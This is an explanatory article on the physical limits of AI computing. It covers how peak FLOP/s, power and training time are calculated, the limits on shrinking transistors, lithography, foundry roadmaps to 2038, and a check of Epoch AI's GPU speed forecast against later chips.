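# Physical limits to AI computing: transistor size, heat removal and parallel training

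## What sets the speed of a chip and of a training run

Physics and engineering limit how much arithmetic machines can do for artificial intelligence. The limits concern the size of the switches on a chip, the energy each operation uses, the rate at which a chip can shed heat, and the number of chips that can usefully share one job. Modern AI needs a huge amount of arithmetic. Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts text well. Researchers measure this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does per second.

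Training compute for the leading models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 every year from 2010 to 2024, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Training runs became longer and used more chips, and the chips became faster. The original Transformer of 2017, whose design underlies today's language models, trained for 12 hours on 8 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained for about two months on around 16,000 GPUs. That is 2,000 times as many chips for roughly 120 times as long, not counting any gain in chip speed.

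### Transistors, clock cycles and cores

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage at one terminal controls whether current passes between two others. A few transistors wired together can compute a simple logical function, and a few thousand can multiply two numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on its die, the 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon that carries its circuits (NVIDIA, 2022). Manufacturers fitted in so many by making each one smaller.

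Switching takes time, and signals traveling through different parts of a circuit arrive at different times. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps them in step. At each pulse, the circuits pass on their results and take in new inputs. The time between pulses is a clock cycle. A chip running at 1.83 gigahertz goes through 1.83 billion cycles a second, each lasting a little over half a nanosecond. A cycle must last at least as long as the slowest chain of switches takes to settle.

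A core is a unit that does arithmetic alongside many others. The version of the H100 used in large training clusters has 132 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 ordinary cores and 4 tensor cores. An ordinary core can do one multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two FLOP. A tensor core can do 1,024 FLOP per cycle on 16-bit numbers, but only when multiplying small blocks of matrices.

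That restriction matters little, because most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and every number in the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights form a grid, or matrix. The inputs for many tokens (words or fragments of words), placed side by side, form a second matrix, and the layer's main job is to multiply the two. With *D* inputs, *F* outputs and *B* tokens, there are *B* × *F* sums to compute, each with *D* multiplications and almost as many additions, so the layer takes about 2*BDF* FLOP. A network also has to normalise numbers and apply simple functions to them one at a time, but *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) sorted the operations in transformer training into classes and found that matrix multiplication was the most compute-intensive. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook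 How To Scale Your Model, which Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind in 2025, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

None of those *B* × *F* sums depends on any other, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once. This is why adding cores has helped AI so much more than ordinary software, where one instruction often has to wait for the previous one to finish.

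### Peak speed and precision

The top speed of a chip is a product of three factors:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per cycle × clock rate

The arithmetic units are the cores that do the kind of work in question, operations per cycle is the number of FLOP each core completes in a clock cycle, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second. Multiplying the three for the H100's tensor cores gives 528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which rounds to 10^15. NVIDIA's specification page for the H100 lists twice as much, 1,979 teraFLOPS, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That figure applies only when a regular pattern of zeros among the weights lets the chip skip half the multiplications, so How To Scale Your Model halves it. Anyone comparing chips by their data sheets has to check whether the listed speeds assume this pattern.

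The formula also shows where a gain in speed came from. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a contributor applied it to successive generations of chips. A V100, from 2017, has 80 multiprocessors that each do 1,024 FLOP per cycle, at 1.37 gigahertz in the variant he used. The H100 has 132 that each do 4,096, at 1.83 gigahertz. Peak speed rose almost ninefold, and nearly all of the gain came from doing more operations at the same time. The work each multiprocessor does per cycle rose by a factor of 4, the number of multiprocessors by 1.65, and the clock speed by 1.3.

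Using shorter numbers can also make a chip faster. Precision is the number of bits that a computer uses for each number. In a floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent (which sets how large or small the number can be) and the rest hold the digits. FP32 has 32 bits, FP16 has 16 and FP8 has 8. One of the two FP8 formats on the H100 gives 4 bits to the exponent and 3 to the digits, so it can represent only eight values from 1 up to but not including 2. Such coarse numbers are often good enough for a neural network, whose outputs are sums over thousands of terms, and the circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller.

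The table gives the H100's peak speed at four precisions, using half of NVIDIA's figure where that figure assumes the pattern of zeros. The last column divides each peak speed by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts.

| Format | Bits | Peak (10^12 FLOP/s) | Operations per joule (10^12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 32 | 67 | 0.10 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 19 | 495 | 0.71 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 16 | 989 | 1.4 |
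| FP8, tensor cores | 8 | 1,979 | 2.8 |

The peak rises about fifteenfold from FP32 to FP16, although the numbers are only half as long. Most of that increase comes from the tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) likewise attributes the speed-up at low precision to how much of the chip designers devoted to those formats, as well as to the shorter numbers. From FP16 to FP8, both of which use tensor cores here, the peak doubles. Precision can't be lowered indefinitely, since halving 16 bits four times leaves a single bit, and training tends to suffer well before that.

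### Power

chip power = FLOP/s ÷ FLOP per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's power in watts is its speed divided by its energy efficiency (the operations it does per joule). Dividing the H100's speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s by its power of 700 watts therefore gives its efficiency, about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. This is an average over the whole device, so it includes the energy for fetching numbers from memory and sending them along wires. It also assumes that the chip draws NVIDIA's maximum power, so it is accurate to within perhaps a few tens of per cent.

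Nearly all of the H100's 700 watts turns into heat. A chip ten times as fast with the same efficiency would draw 7 kilowatts and have to shed nearly all of it as heat. Speed can therefore grow faster than efficiency only as far as cooling allows. It has grown somewhat faster. In Epoch AI's data on machine-learning chips from 2010 to 2023, FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and FP32 efficiency every 3.0 years. Taken at face value, these rates imply that power per chip doubled about once a decade. For much of the industry's history, falling voltages limited power as the number of transistors grew, but this effect has largely ended.

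### How a training run proceeds

Training repeats one routine, the gradient step, a very large number of times. Each step begins with a batch of tokens from the training text. The earlier language models GPT-3 and Falcon-180B used batches of about 4 million tokens. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, with each layer working on the output of the one before, and the last layer predicts every next token. Comparing these predictions with the real text gives a measure of error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates of change are the gradient. Finally, the weight update shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

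The work within a training step parallelizes well, but the steps must run one after another because each batch needs the weights updated in the previous step. The layers within a step must also run in order.

In the forward pass, a layer with *D* × *F* weights does 2*BDF* FLOP for *B* tokens, or 2 FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, since each layer needs one matrix multiplication to get the gradient of its own weights and another to get the signal it passes to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio Epoch AI adopts from a 2022 study of how best to divide compute between model size and data, a model with 400 billion parameters trains on 8 trillion tokens. This requires about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and, with 4 million tokens per batch, 2 million gradient steps.

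How long this takes depends on the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves, and it is always below one. According to How To Scale Your Model, an H100 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its peak on large matrix multiplications. Whole training runs reach only 20 to 70%, according to Epoch AI, depending on the size of the model and how developers divide it among chips. Much of the loss comes from waiting for memory or for other chips, and the waits for other chips are longer. Memory cells respond in tens of nanoseconds while transistors switch in less than one, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, so a core with no other work can sit idle for dozens of cycles until its data arrives.

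If the 400-billion-parameter model trains on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the chips together deliver 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s and finish in about 35 days, taking roughly 1.5 seconds per gradient step. With twice as many chips at the same utilisation, the run would take half as long, and each step would have to finish in about 0.75 seconds. The central problem of parallel training is keeping utilisation from falling as chips are added.

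Developers could instead train for longer. Epoch AI observes that few runs exceed six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime and developers don't want to release an obsolete model. Estimates of how large a run can get therefore assume a fixed duration, often three months, and are based on what the other factors allow in that time.

### What it means for a limit to bind

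A limit binds when it alone currently holds down the total speed, so easing any other limit would not increase that speed. The consequences of a binding limit can vary widely.

The difficulty of shrinking transistors may only slow progress. A doubling time of 2.3 years for chip speed means growth of about 35% a year. If the doubling time stretched to five years, growth would drop to 15% a year, and developers would get the same improvements later. Because training compute grew by 4 to 5 times a year, a factor of at least three a year must have come from more chips, longer runs and lower precision rather than from this trend in FP32 speed. A slowdown in chip speed would hurt, but judging by that record, it would reduce only the smaller part of the growth.

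A limit can also lower efficiency in a way that a developer can offset by buying more chips. If utilisation in the example above fell from 40% to 20%, the developer could still finish in 35 days by using 32,000 chips instead of 16,000, at about twice the price. Bandwidth, the amount of data that a memory or a link can move per second, typically limits training in this way. Epoch AI estimated that, with the hardware and methods of 2024, three-month runs would begin to lose utilisation badly at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the size of the example. Larger runs would still be possible, but developers would have to pay for many idle cores.

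A wall is a limit that no number of extra chips can get a training run past. Epoch AI estimated that one of these, the latency wall, limits a three-month run to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Bigger models generally need more gradient steps, which have to happen one after another, and every step includes messages between chips that take some minimum time, called latency, however many chips there are. The figure depends on its assumptions. A longer run would raise it, and so would larger batches, because fewer steps would then cover the same text. Most walls in this subject similarly depend on what their authors have held fixed.

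Transistor size, energy per operation and heat removal limit the peak FLOP/s of a single chip. A developer who cannot get a faster chip can add more chips, as the industry has done for years. Adding chips stops helping when the limit is on a single training run, because the difficulty there is getting more chips to cooperate on one sequence of steps. A company at the latency wall could still use its spare chips for a second model, experiments or answering users' requests, so its total computing could keep growing even if its largest model did not.

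Using separate runs does not avoid the limits on total computing. The 16,000 H100s in the example draw up to 11 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking or the rest of the servers. Ten independent runs of that size need ten times the electricity and chips.

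## How small transistors can get

The transistors on an AI chip are field-effect transistors. In each one, a short strip of silicon called the channel connects two terminals, the source and the drain. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. Engineers still call this layer the oxide because for decades it was silicon dioxide. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that reaches through the oxide. In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage pulls electrons into the channel so that current can flow. Without it, the channel holds very few free electrons and the current almost stops. A p-type transistor responds to the opposite voltage, and logic circuits pair the two types so that one is off whenever the other is on.

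Whether such a transistor works as a switch depends on its gate length (how much of the path from source to drain the gate covers) and the thickness of its oxide and channel. In recent designs the channel is an upright fin or a flat sheet, so its thickness is the width of the fin or the depth of the sheet. The number of transistors that fit on a die depends on gate pitch, which is the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next, and wire pitch, which is the same measure for the finest metal wires above the transistors.

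The number in a process node's name doesn't match the size of any physical part. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the plans of the Belgian research centre imec, gives the "2 nanometre" node N2 a gate pitch of 48 nm and a wire pitch of 22 nm. Node names also don't reliably rank different companies' processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the N3 process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a gate pitch of 45 nm, tighter than imec's figure for N2.

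The node names go from N2 (2 nm) to A14 (14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm), A10 and A7, with the length in the name shrinking by a factor of about 0.7 each time. Shrinking every length on the chip by that factor would halve the area of each transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, but the real lengths no longer shrink that much at each step. imec's list runs to A2, or 0.2 nm, in about 2041. That is less than half the distance over which a silicon crystal's structure repeats.

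### Leakage through thin barriers

An electron has a small chance of crossing a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, because its wave extends into the barrier and a little of it comes out on the far side. Physicists call this tunnelling. For a barrier of thickness *d*, the chance is roughly

e^(−2κ*d*), with κ = √(2*m*φ) / ħ

where φ is the height of the barrier, *m* the electron's effective mass inside it and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Textbook values for silicon dioxide (3.1 electronvolts, and 0.4 of a free electron's mass) give a κ of about 5.7 per nanometre. Taking away 0.2 nm of oxide therefore raises the leakage about tenfold, and taking away 0.6 nm raises it almost a thousandfold.

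Manufacturers avoided this problem by changing the insulator. The gate's effect on the channel depends on the insulator's permittivity (how strongly it responds to an electric field) divided by its thickness. A material with five times the permittivity can therefore be five times as thick with the same effect on the channel, and the extra thickness suppresses tunnelling. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), a chapter of the chip industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, lists these insulators among the major innovations behind continued scaling.

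Electrons can also tunnel along the channel, from source to drain, when the gate is very short. A thicker insulator does not prevent this. The barrier in the channel is much lower than the oxide's, so electrons can tunnel farther. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a projected tunnelling limit of 1 to 3 nm.

### Losing control of a short channel

Another problem appears while gates are still too long for much tunnelling. The drain carries a voltage too, and its field also acts on the channel. In a long channel it affects only the near end. In a short one it reaches far enough to lower the barrier at the source, and current leaks through a transistor that should be off. Engineers estimate the reach of the drain's field with a length λ:

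λ = √[(ε_channel / ε_oxide) × t_channel × t_oxide / *n*]

Here *t* stands for thickness, ε for permittivity and *n* for the number of sides on which the gate covers the channel. The gate must be several times longer than λ. For a silicon channel 5 nm thick and an oxide equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide, λ is about 3.9 nm with the gate on one side and 1.9 nm with the gate on all four. Thinning the channel to 0.7 nm would reduce the four-sided λ to about 0.7 nm.

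This is why manufacturers have changed the transistor's shape twice. In the older planar design, the gate lay on top of a thick slab of silicon and had to be at least about 30 nm long to work, according to a 2024 analysis on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. From around the 14 nm node, manufacturers made the channel a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. Fins can get only so tall, and they interfere with each other if they are too close together, so the newest designs use a stack of flat nanosheets with the gate wrapped all the way round each one. Designers can also make the sheets wider for more current or narrower for less power.

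There is a limit to how thin the silicon in a transistor can be. Lammers reported in the trade press that Intel researchers built transistors with a 6 nm gate and found that electrons still moved freely in silicon sheets 3 nm thick. In thinner sheets, electrons scattered off the surfaces, which reduced the current. Shorter gates probably need a different material, such as molybdenum disulphide, which forms stable layers less than a nanometre thick. SemiWiki estimates that the shortest gate on such a layer would be about 5 nm. Intel (2023) announced prototypes of n-type and p-type transistors made from this family of materials, but SemiWiki doesn't expect them in production before the middle or late 2030s.

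Stacking transistors in pairs saves area but doesn't improve the gate's control of the channel. The n-type transistor sits on top of the p-type one, or the reverse, whereas today's chips place the two side by side with a gap between them. Intel's experiments suggest that stacking could shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50%, according to the guide to imec's roadmap. TSMC has built a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, from a stacked pair at a gate pitch of 48 nm. In 2024 SemiWiki expected mass production around 2029, while imec's 2026 roadmap has it starting around 2033.

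### Random variation and the limits of printing

A chip with 80 billion transistors needs them to be nearly alike. A silicon sheet 5 nm thick is about ten repeats of the crystal structure deep, so an error of one repeat changes its thickness by about a tenth, which also changes the voltage at which the transistor switches.

Much of the variation comes from lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. A machine projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive film called the resist. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Photons arrive at random, so if a spot absorbs *N* photons on average, the number varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. That is 5% for a square that absorbs 400 photons on average, and 10% for a square half as wide, which absorbs 100. As a result, some contact holes come out too small or go missing,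 and some neighbouring lines merge.

Using more light reduces the variation in features caused by the randomness of photons. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the dose has to rise about threefold over four nodes to keep features uniform enough. With the same light source, tripling the dose triples the exposure time, which raises the cost per wafer.

The wavelength sets how fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure:

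smallest line ≈ 0.32 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor of 0.32 is inferred from the performance of current machines. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33 and print 13 nm lines, while the new High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55 and print 8 nm lines.

These limits apply to a single exposure, but manufacturers can use several. They print one set of lines, shift the pattern, and print a second set in the gaps. N2's wire pitch of 22 nm already implies lines about 11 nm wide, finer than a standard machine prints in one exposure. Extra exposures add processing steps and more chances to misalign the patterns.

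High-NA avoids some of those steps, but its depth of focus is only a little over a third of the former value, because depth of focus falls with the square of the aperture. The resist therefore has to be thinner, so it absorbs fewer photons and the random variation gets worse. Each exposure also covers half the former area, 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres. NVIDIA's H100 die is almost twice that size, at 814 square millimetres. To make a product that large, a manufacturer would have to stitch two exposures together, use larger masks (the plates that carry the pattern), or assemble it from smaller dies.

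### What the published floors limit

Researchers have published several figures for the smallest possible transistor. The figures apply to different parts of the transistor, so they are not competing estimates of one quantity. Epoch AI collected those from 0.5 to 3 nm, and the magazine Asterisk reports the last one in the table.

| Floor | Dimension | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nm | Gate length, any silicon transistor | Repeat distance of the silicon crystal |
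| 0.7 nm | Fin width | Prototype of 2020, with a fin of molybdenum disulphide |
| 1.3 nm | Oxide thickness | 0.7 nm for an ideal layer plus 0.6 nm for rough surfaces (2000) |
| 3 nm | Gate length, silicon | Estimate from the state of the art in 2010 |
| 4–5 nm | Gate length | Heat switching the transistor at random (2015) |

Epoch AI's table lists 1.3 nm as a gate width, but the argument for that limit is about the oxide. The limit applies to silicon dioxide, and the switch to other insulators has made it much less relevant. The 0.5 nm limit follows from geometry alone and applies only to parts made of silicon. Asterisk mentions a team at Tsinghua University that claims a 0.34 nm transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulphide. The 0.7 nm figure is the record fin thickness, set by one laboratory device, and is little evidence of whether a factory could make 80 billion fins that thin.

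The 3 nm and 4–5 nm lower limits on gate length are more relevant to real chips. Intel has made 6 nm gates in the laboratory, so silicon gates may be able to shrink by at most another factor of two. The thermal limit depends on the material, according to Asterisk.

Epoch AI's forecast of GPU speeds treated 0.7 nm as a hard limit on transistor size and used node names to measure that size, because the two had decreased together in the past. Node names now seem to be an unreliable measure. N2's name already puts it below the 3 nm floor, and A5's name would put it below 0.7 nm in about 2035, when its gates would still be 42 nm apart.

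### How far apart transistors really are

The H100's die has about 10,000 square nanometres of area per transistor, equivalent to a square 100 nm on a side. A square 0.7 nm on a side would be 20,000 times smaller, so chips could become far denser if the published minimum transistor sizes were the only limit on density.

Part of the gap is easy to explain. SemiWiki's analysis looked at ten dies of the 7 nm and 5 nm generations, one of them an NVIDIA GPU, and found that logic took up slightly less than half the area. Memory took slightly less than a third, and the rest went to circuits such as those that carry signals on and off the chip. Even in the densest logic, though, transistors are tens of nanometres apart, because the gate is only a small part of what has to fit:

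gate pitch = gate length + contact width + 2 × spacer thickness

The contact is the metal plug that carries current into the source or drain, and insulating walls called spacers separate it from the gates on either side. SemiWiki's analysis estimates that a 5 nm gate on an atomically thin channel would allow a gate pitch of about 30 nm, which leaves 25 nm for the contact and spacers. Even a zero-length gate would only reduce the pitch to 25 nm. Narrower contacts have more resistance, and thinner spacers let the gate and contact store more charge between them, which slows switching. Designers can make the contact smaller by making the spacers larger, or the reverse, but they can't make both much smaller.

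Thinner wires also have higher resistance. A wire's resistance is its length times its resistivity, divided by its cross-sectional area, so halving the width and height quadruples the resistance per unit of length. Copper wires also need a lining to keep the copper from spreading into the insulator, and the lining doesn't shrink in proportion. With 2 nm of lining on each side, a wire 11 nm wide has room for only 7 nm of copper. Electrons scatter more often off the surfaces of such narrow copper, which adds resistance. *More Moore* describes wire resistance as rising exponentially by 2020. If wires get too close together, the insulator between them eventually breaks down.

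Forecasters have underestimated the difficulty of shrinking transistors before. Global Sources' *Roadmap says CMOS ends 2024* reported that one of the first IRDS white papers forecast that gate length would stop shrinking at about 12 nm and gate pitch at 24 nm, and that shrinking would keep reducing costs until 2024. In 2026, gate pitch is about twice the predicted 24 nm.

### The roadmap to 2038

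*More Moore* forecast that the shrinking of pitches would "slow down and saturate around 2028". The engineering society IEEE has since published further editions of its *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems*, most recently a 2025 update. In imec's 2026 roadmap, gate pitch stops shrinking slightly later, at A10. The table gives imec's figures as Tom's Hardware reported them. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of a fixed height. Gate pitch times cell height is the area of a strip that holds one n-type and one p-type transistor, so it is a rough measure of logic density.

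| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Strip area (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | current | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

Transistor density slightly more than triples in twelve years, which means it doubles about every seven. Doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, would multiply it by 64. Gate pitch contributes only a factor of 1.2, and shorter cells contribute the other factor of 2.6. From A7 onwards, imec relies on stacking transistors in pairs to shorten the cells, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre without making them smaller.

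Other estimates of the remaining gains are higher. SemiWiki estimates that combining atomically thin channels with stacked pairs of transistors could allow about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre of logic, five times the 2024 figure. Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate of a 20- to 100-fold gain, depending on how well manufacturers can stack dies.

TSMC's announced near-term plans are close to imec's. TSMC (2025) said that A14 would enter production in 2028 with over 20% more logic density than N2, which was due to enter volume production in late 2025. TSMC (2026) announced A13, which is due in 2029 and takes up 6% less area than A14. Together, the two steps would make logic about 1.28 times as dense in four years, compared with 4 times at the old pace. At that rate, density would double roughly every eleven years, though it may double slightly faster because TSMC gives A14's gain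 as a minimum.

A13 makes the slowdown look worse than it is because it is only a small optical shrink of A14, which lets customers keep their A14 designs almost unchanged. TSMC intends A13 and A14 for phones and other personal devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). For AI chips, TSMC plans A16 in 2027 and A12 in 2029, which both deliver power from the back of the chip. A16 offers 7 to 10% more density than N2P, an improved N2. TSMC has given no figure for A12, though Tom's Hardware expects its gain over A16 to be similar to A14's gain over N2. These gains are all far from a doubling, and they also fall short of the target in *More Moore*, a cut in area of more than 30% every two to three years.

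### Memory cells

Chips keep the data they are about to use in SRAM, a fast memory built on the same die as the logic. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. A 2024 SemiWiki analysis found that the cell had "virtually stopped" shrinking in the most advanced manufacturing processes. Its layout was already very compact, so it gains less from the rearrangements that make logic cells shorter. Its transistors also have to match each other closely for the cell to hold its bit, and random variation makes them harder to match as they shrink.

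When memory cells stop shrinking, they limit how much the whole die can shrink. If half of a die is logic and only the logic shrinks, doubling logic density reduces the die to three quarters of its original area, and no improvement in logic can reduce it below half. A designer can use the freed space for more cores instead, but each core will then have less memory.

SRAM may be starting to shrink again. TSMC calculates "chip density" for a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. Tom's Hardware lists A14's gain in chip density as 1.2 times, compared with 1.23 times for logic alone. These figures imply that the memory and analogue parts together become about 17% denser. Because the chip figure is rounded, their combined gain could be anywhere from about 8 to 27%, and TSMC doesn't say how much of it comes from SRAM. Stacking transistors in pairs would help more. According to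 SemiWiki's analysis, it should cut the SRAM cell's area nearly in half, though this would be a one-time gain.

### Physical and economic reasons for the slowdown

Spending more would overcome some of these obstacles, and high-NA lithography is the clearest example. Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* reports that imec has used a high-NA machine to print lines at a 20 nm pitch in a single exposure. IBM (2026) says the technology is on track for nodes below 2 nm, and Intel plans to use it from 2027 or 2028. TSMC does not plan to use it for any node through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice-president there, said that its engineers kept finding ways to scale without it and called it "very, very expensive". Evidently, something other than the resolution of standard machines limits TSMC to gains of 20%.

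Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has risen since. SemiWiki, by contrast, estimates that the cost per logic transistor still falls modestly over the longer run, despite increases at TSMC's 2 nm node and with the first stacked pairs. Under either estimate, customers have little reason to hurry to a new node just to save money.

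The problem with stacked pairs of transistors is also partly economic, because they need more printed layers and each layer adds defects. *Lithography & Patterning* projects that defects per layer would have to fall about tenfold with every node, compared with 20% or less now. A manufacturer that missed this target could still make the chips but would throw more of them away.

Spending more does much less to overcome the limits set by gate length, contact resistance and the resistance of thin wires. A company can pay for research into new materials, and probably should, but no machine on the market will make a 10 nm contact conduct as well as a 20 nm one. AI chips sell for high prices, and Tom's Hardware describes cost as less important for TSMC's AI nodes than for its phone nodes. AI companies may therefore keep paying for denser chips after phone makers stop, but they will still face the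 same limits on gate pitch.

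## How transistor size and core count translate into chip speed

A denser chip is faster only if its designers use the extra transistors to do more arithmetic. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how GPU speed has changed with transistor size. They fitted a formula to data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and projected it forward to the point where transistors stop shrinking. They concluded that GPUs of the present kind would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035. Enough new chips have come out since then to check part of that forecast.

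### A formula with two inputs

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu began with about 150 recorded features of each chip and picked 21 that might plausibly affect speed. They dropped the ones that correlated weakly with speed, the ones that didn't change steadily over the years, and the ones that were by-products of something else on the list. Six remained: the number of cores, the process size, the clock rate and three measures of memory. Two of the six predicted speed almost as well as all six together:

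log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log10(cores) − 0.397 × log10(process size in nm)

Speed here means peak FP32 speed without tensor cores, and process size is the number in the node's name. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed (r² = 0.95), compared with 97% when all six features are used.

Because the formula uses logarithms, its coefficients act as exponents. Doubling the cores at a fixed process size multiplies speed by 2^0.919, or about 1.9. Halving the process size at a fixed number of cores multiplies speed by 2^0.397, or about 1.3.

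Transistor size matters more than its own term in the formula suggests, because many of the added cores exist only because transistors shrank. Halving every length on a die makes room for four times as many transistors, and so for about four times as many cores of the same design. With both changes, the formula gives a speed-up of 4.7, most of which appears in the term for cores. In the fitted trends, core counts doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years, so the cores term accounts for about four fifths of the growth in speed. Process size and core count have a correlation of −0.64, so the regression can't reliably separate their contributions. The paper warns against reading the coefficients as causes.

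Part of the good fit also follows from how peak speed is calculated. For an NVIDIA chip, peak FP32 speed is 2 × cores × clock rate, so it is unsurprising that core count alone gives an r² of 0.94 and that process size adds little more than one percentage point. Process size probably stands in for clock rate, since smaller transistors can switch faster. The correlation between process size and clock rate in the data is −0.60.

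NVIDIA's H100 came out after the data ends, so it makes a fair first test. It has 16,896 ordinary cores and a process size of 4 nm:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × 4.23 − 0.397 × 0.60 ≈ 13.7

The formula predicts about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the H100. NVIDIA's figure is 6.7 × 10^13, about 30% more. The prediction corresponds to a clock rate of about 1.5 gigahertz, while the H100's ordinary cores run at up to 2.0 gigahertz. A 30% gap is small for a formula whose only inputs are a chip's core count and the name of its manufacturing process.

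### The two kinks in the projection

The speed projection extends the trends in process size and core count until each reaches a limit. The fastest GPUs had been doubling in speed every 2.69 years, and the projection departs from that pace twice.

The projected trend in chip speed first changes when transistors stop shrinking. The projection uses 0.7 nm as a hard floor for transistor size. The real limit was expected to be higher, so it was drawn at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and almost all of its probability below 3 nm.

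After that, the only way to get more cores in the projection is to build each one from fewer transistors. The second kink comes when cores can't get any simpler without losing performance. GPUs in the data set have between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those used in large machine-learning experiments have between 2.6 and 12 million. The H100 has about 4.7 million per core. For the limit, the projection uses a distribution with a median of about 1.35 million. An H100 with cores that simple could fit 59,000 of them, 3.5 times as many as it has now.

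Across 1,000 runs of the projection with different draws, the median date was 2030 for the first kink and 2033 for the second, and the final speed was between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s. At a process size of 1.5 nm, the formula converts that range into roughly 23,000 to 280,000 cores. The H100 already had 17,000 cores in 2022, not far below the bottom of the range.

The ceiling is less certain than this tenfold range suggests. Repeating the exercise for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones moved the kinks to 2034 and 2039 and raised the ceiling to between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A physical ceiling should be the same for both groups. The paper attributes the difference to the steeper trend among median GPUs and treats the lower figure as more reliable. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the estimated ceiling depends heavily on which past trend is extended.

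The paper acknowledges that its forecast accounts for heat only indirectly, through some of the published lower limits on transistor size, and leaves out 3D designs, which stack circuits in layers. The forecast also assumes that workloads could use several orders of magnitude more cores with no loss of performance, which the paper describes as uncertain. Heat and imperfect parallelism would lower the ceiling, while stacking and cores simpler than any in the historical data would raise it.

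Their argument about chip area is harder to accept. They cited Pollack's rule, under which performance grows with the square root of area, to argue that even a tenfold increase in die size would make a GPU only about three times as fast. But Pollack's rule applies when designers make a single core more complex. If designers use the extra area for more cores, speed rises almost in proportion, and the paper's own formula gives a factor of 8.3 for ten times the cores. The distinction became important because manufacturers soon began to build AI chips from several large dies.

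Their cost estimate also seems to contain a slip. They convert the ceiling into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar over a chip's three-year life. Three years is about 10^8 seconds, so 10^22 to 10^23 is the chip's total FLOP over that time, not its FLOP per dollar. At a price of 10,000 dollars, the chip would deliver 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

### Checking the forecast against later chips

The forecast was for FP32 speed on ordinary cores, so a fair test has to use the same measure. Epoch AI has since compiled manufacturers' peak speeds for many AI chips, and the table gives some of the fastest, in units of 10^14 FLOP/s.

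| Chip | Released | FP32, ordinary cores | TF32, tensor cores | FP16, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | September 2022 | 0.67 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 13 |
| NVIDIA B200 | March 2024 | 0.62 | 11 | 22 |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 13 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 0.80 | 12 | 25 |

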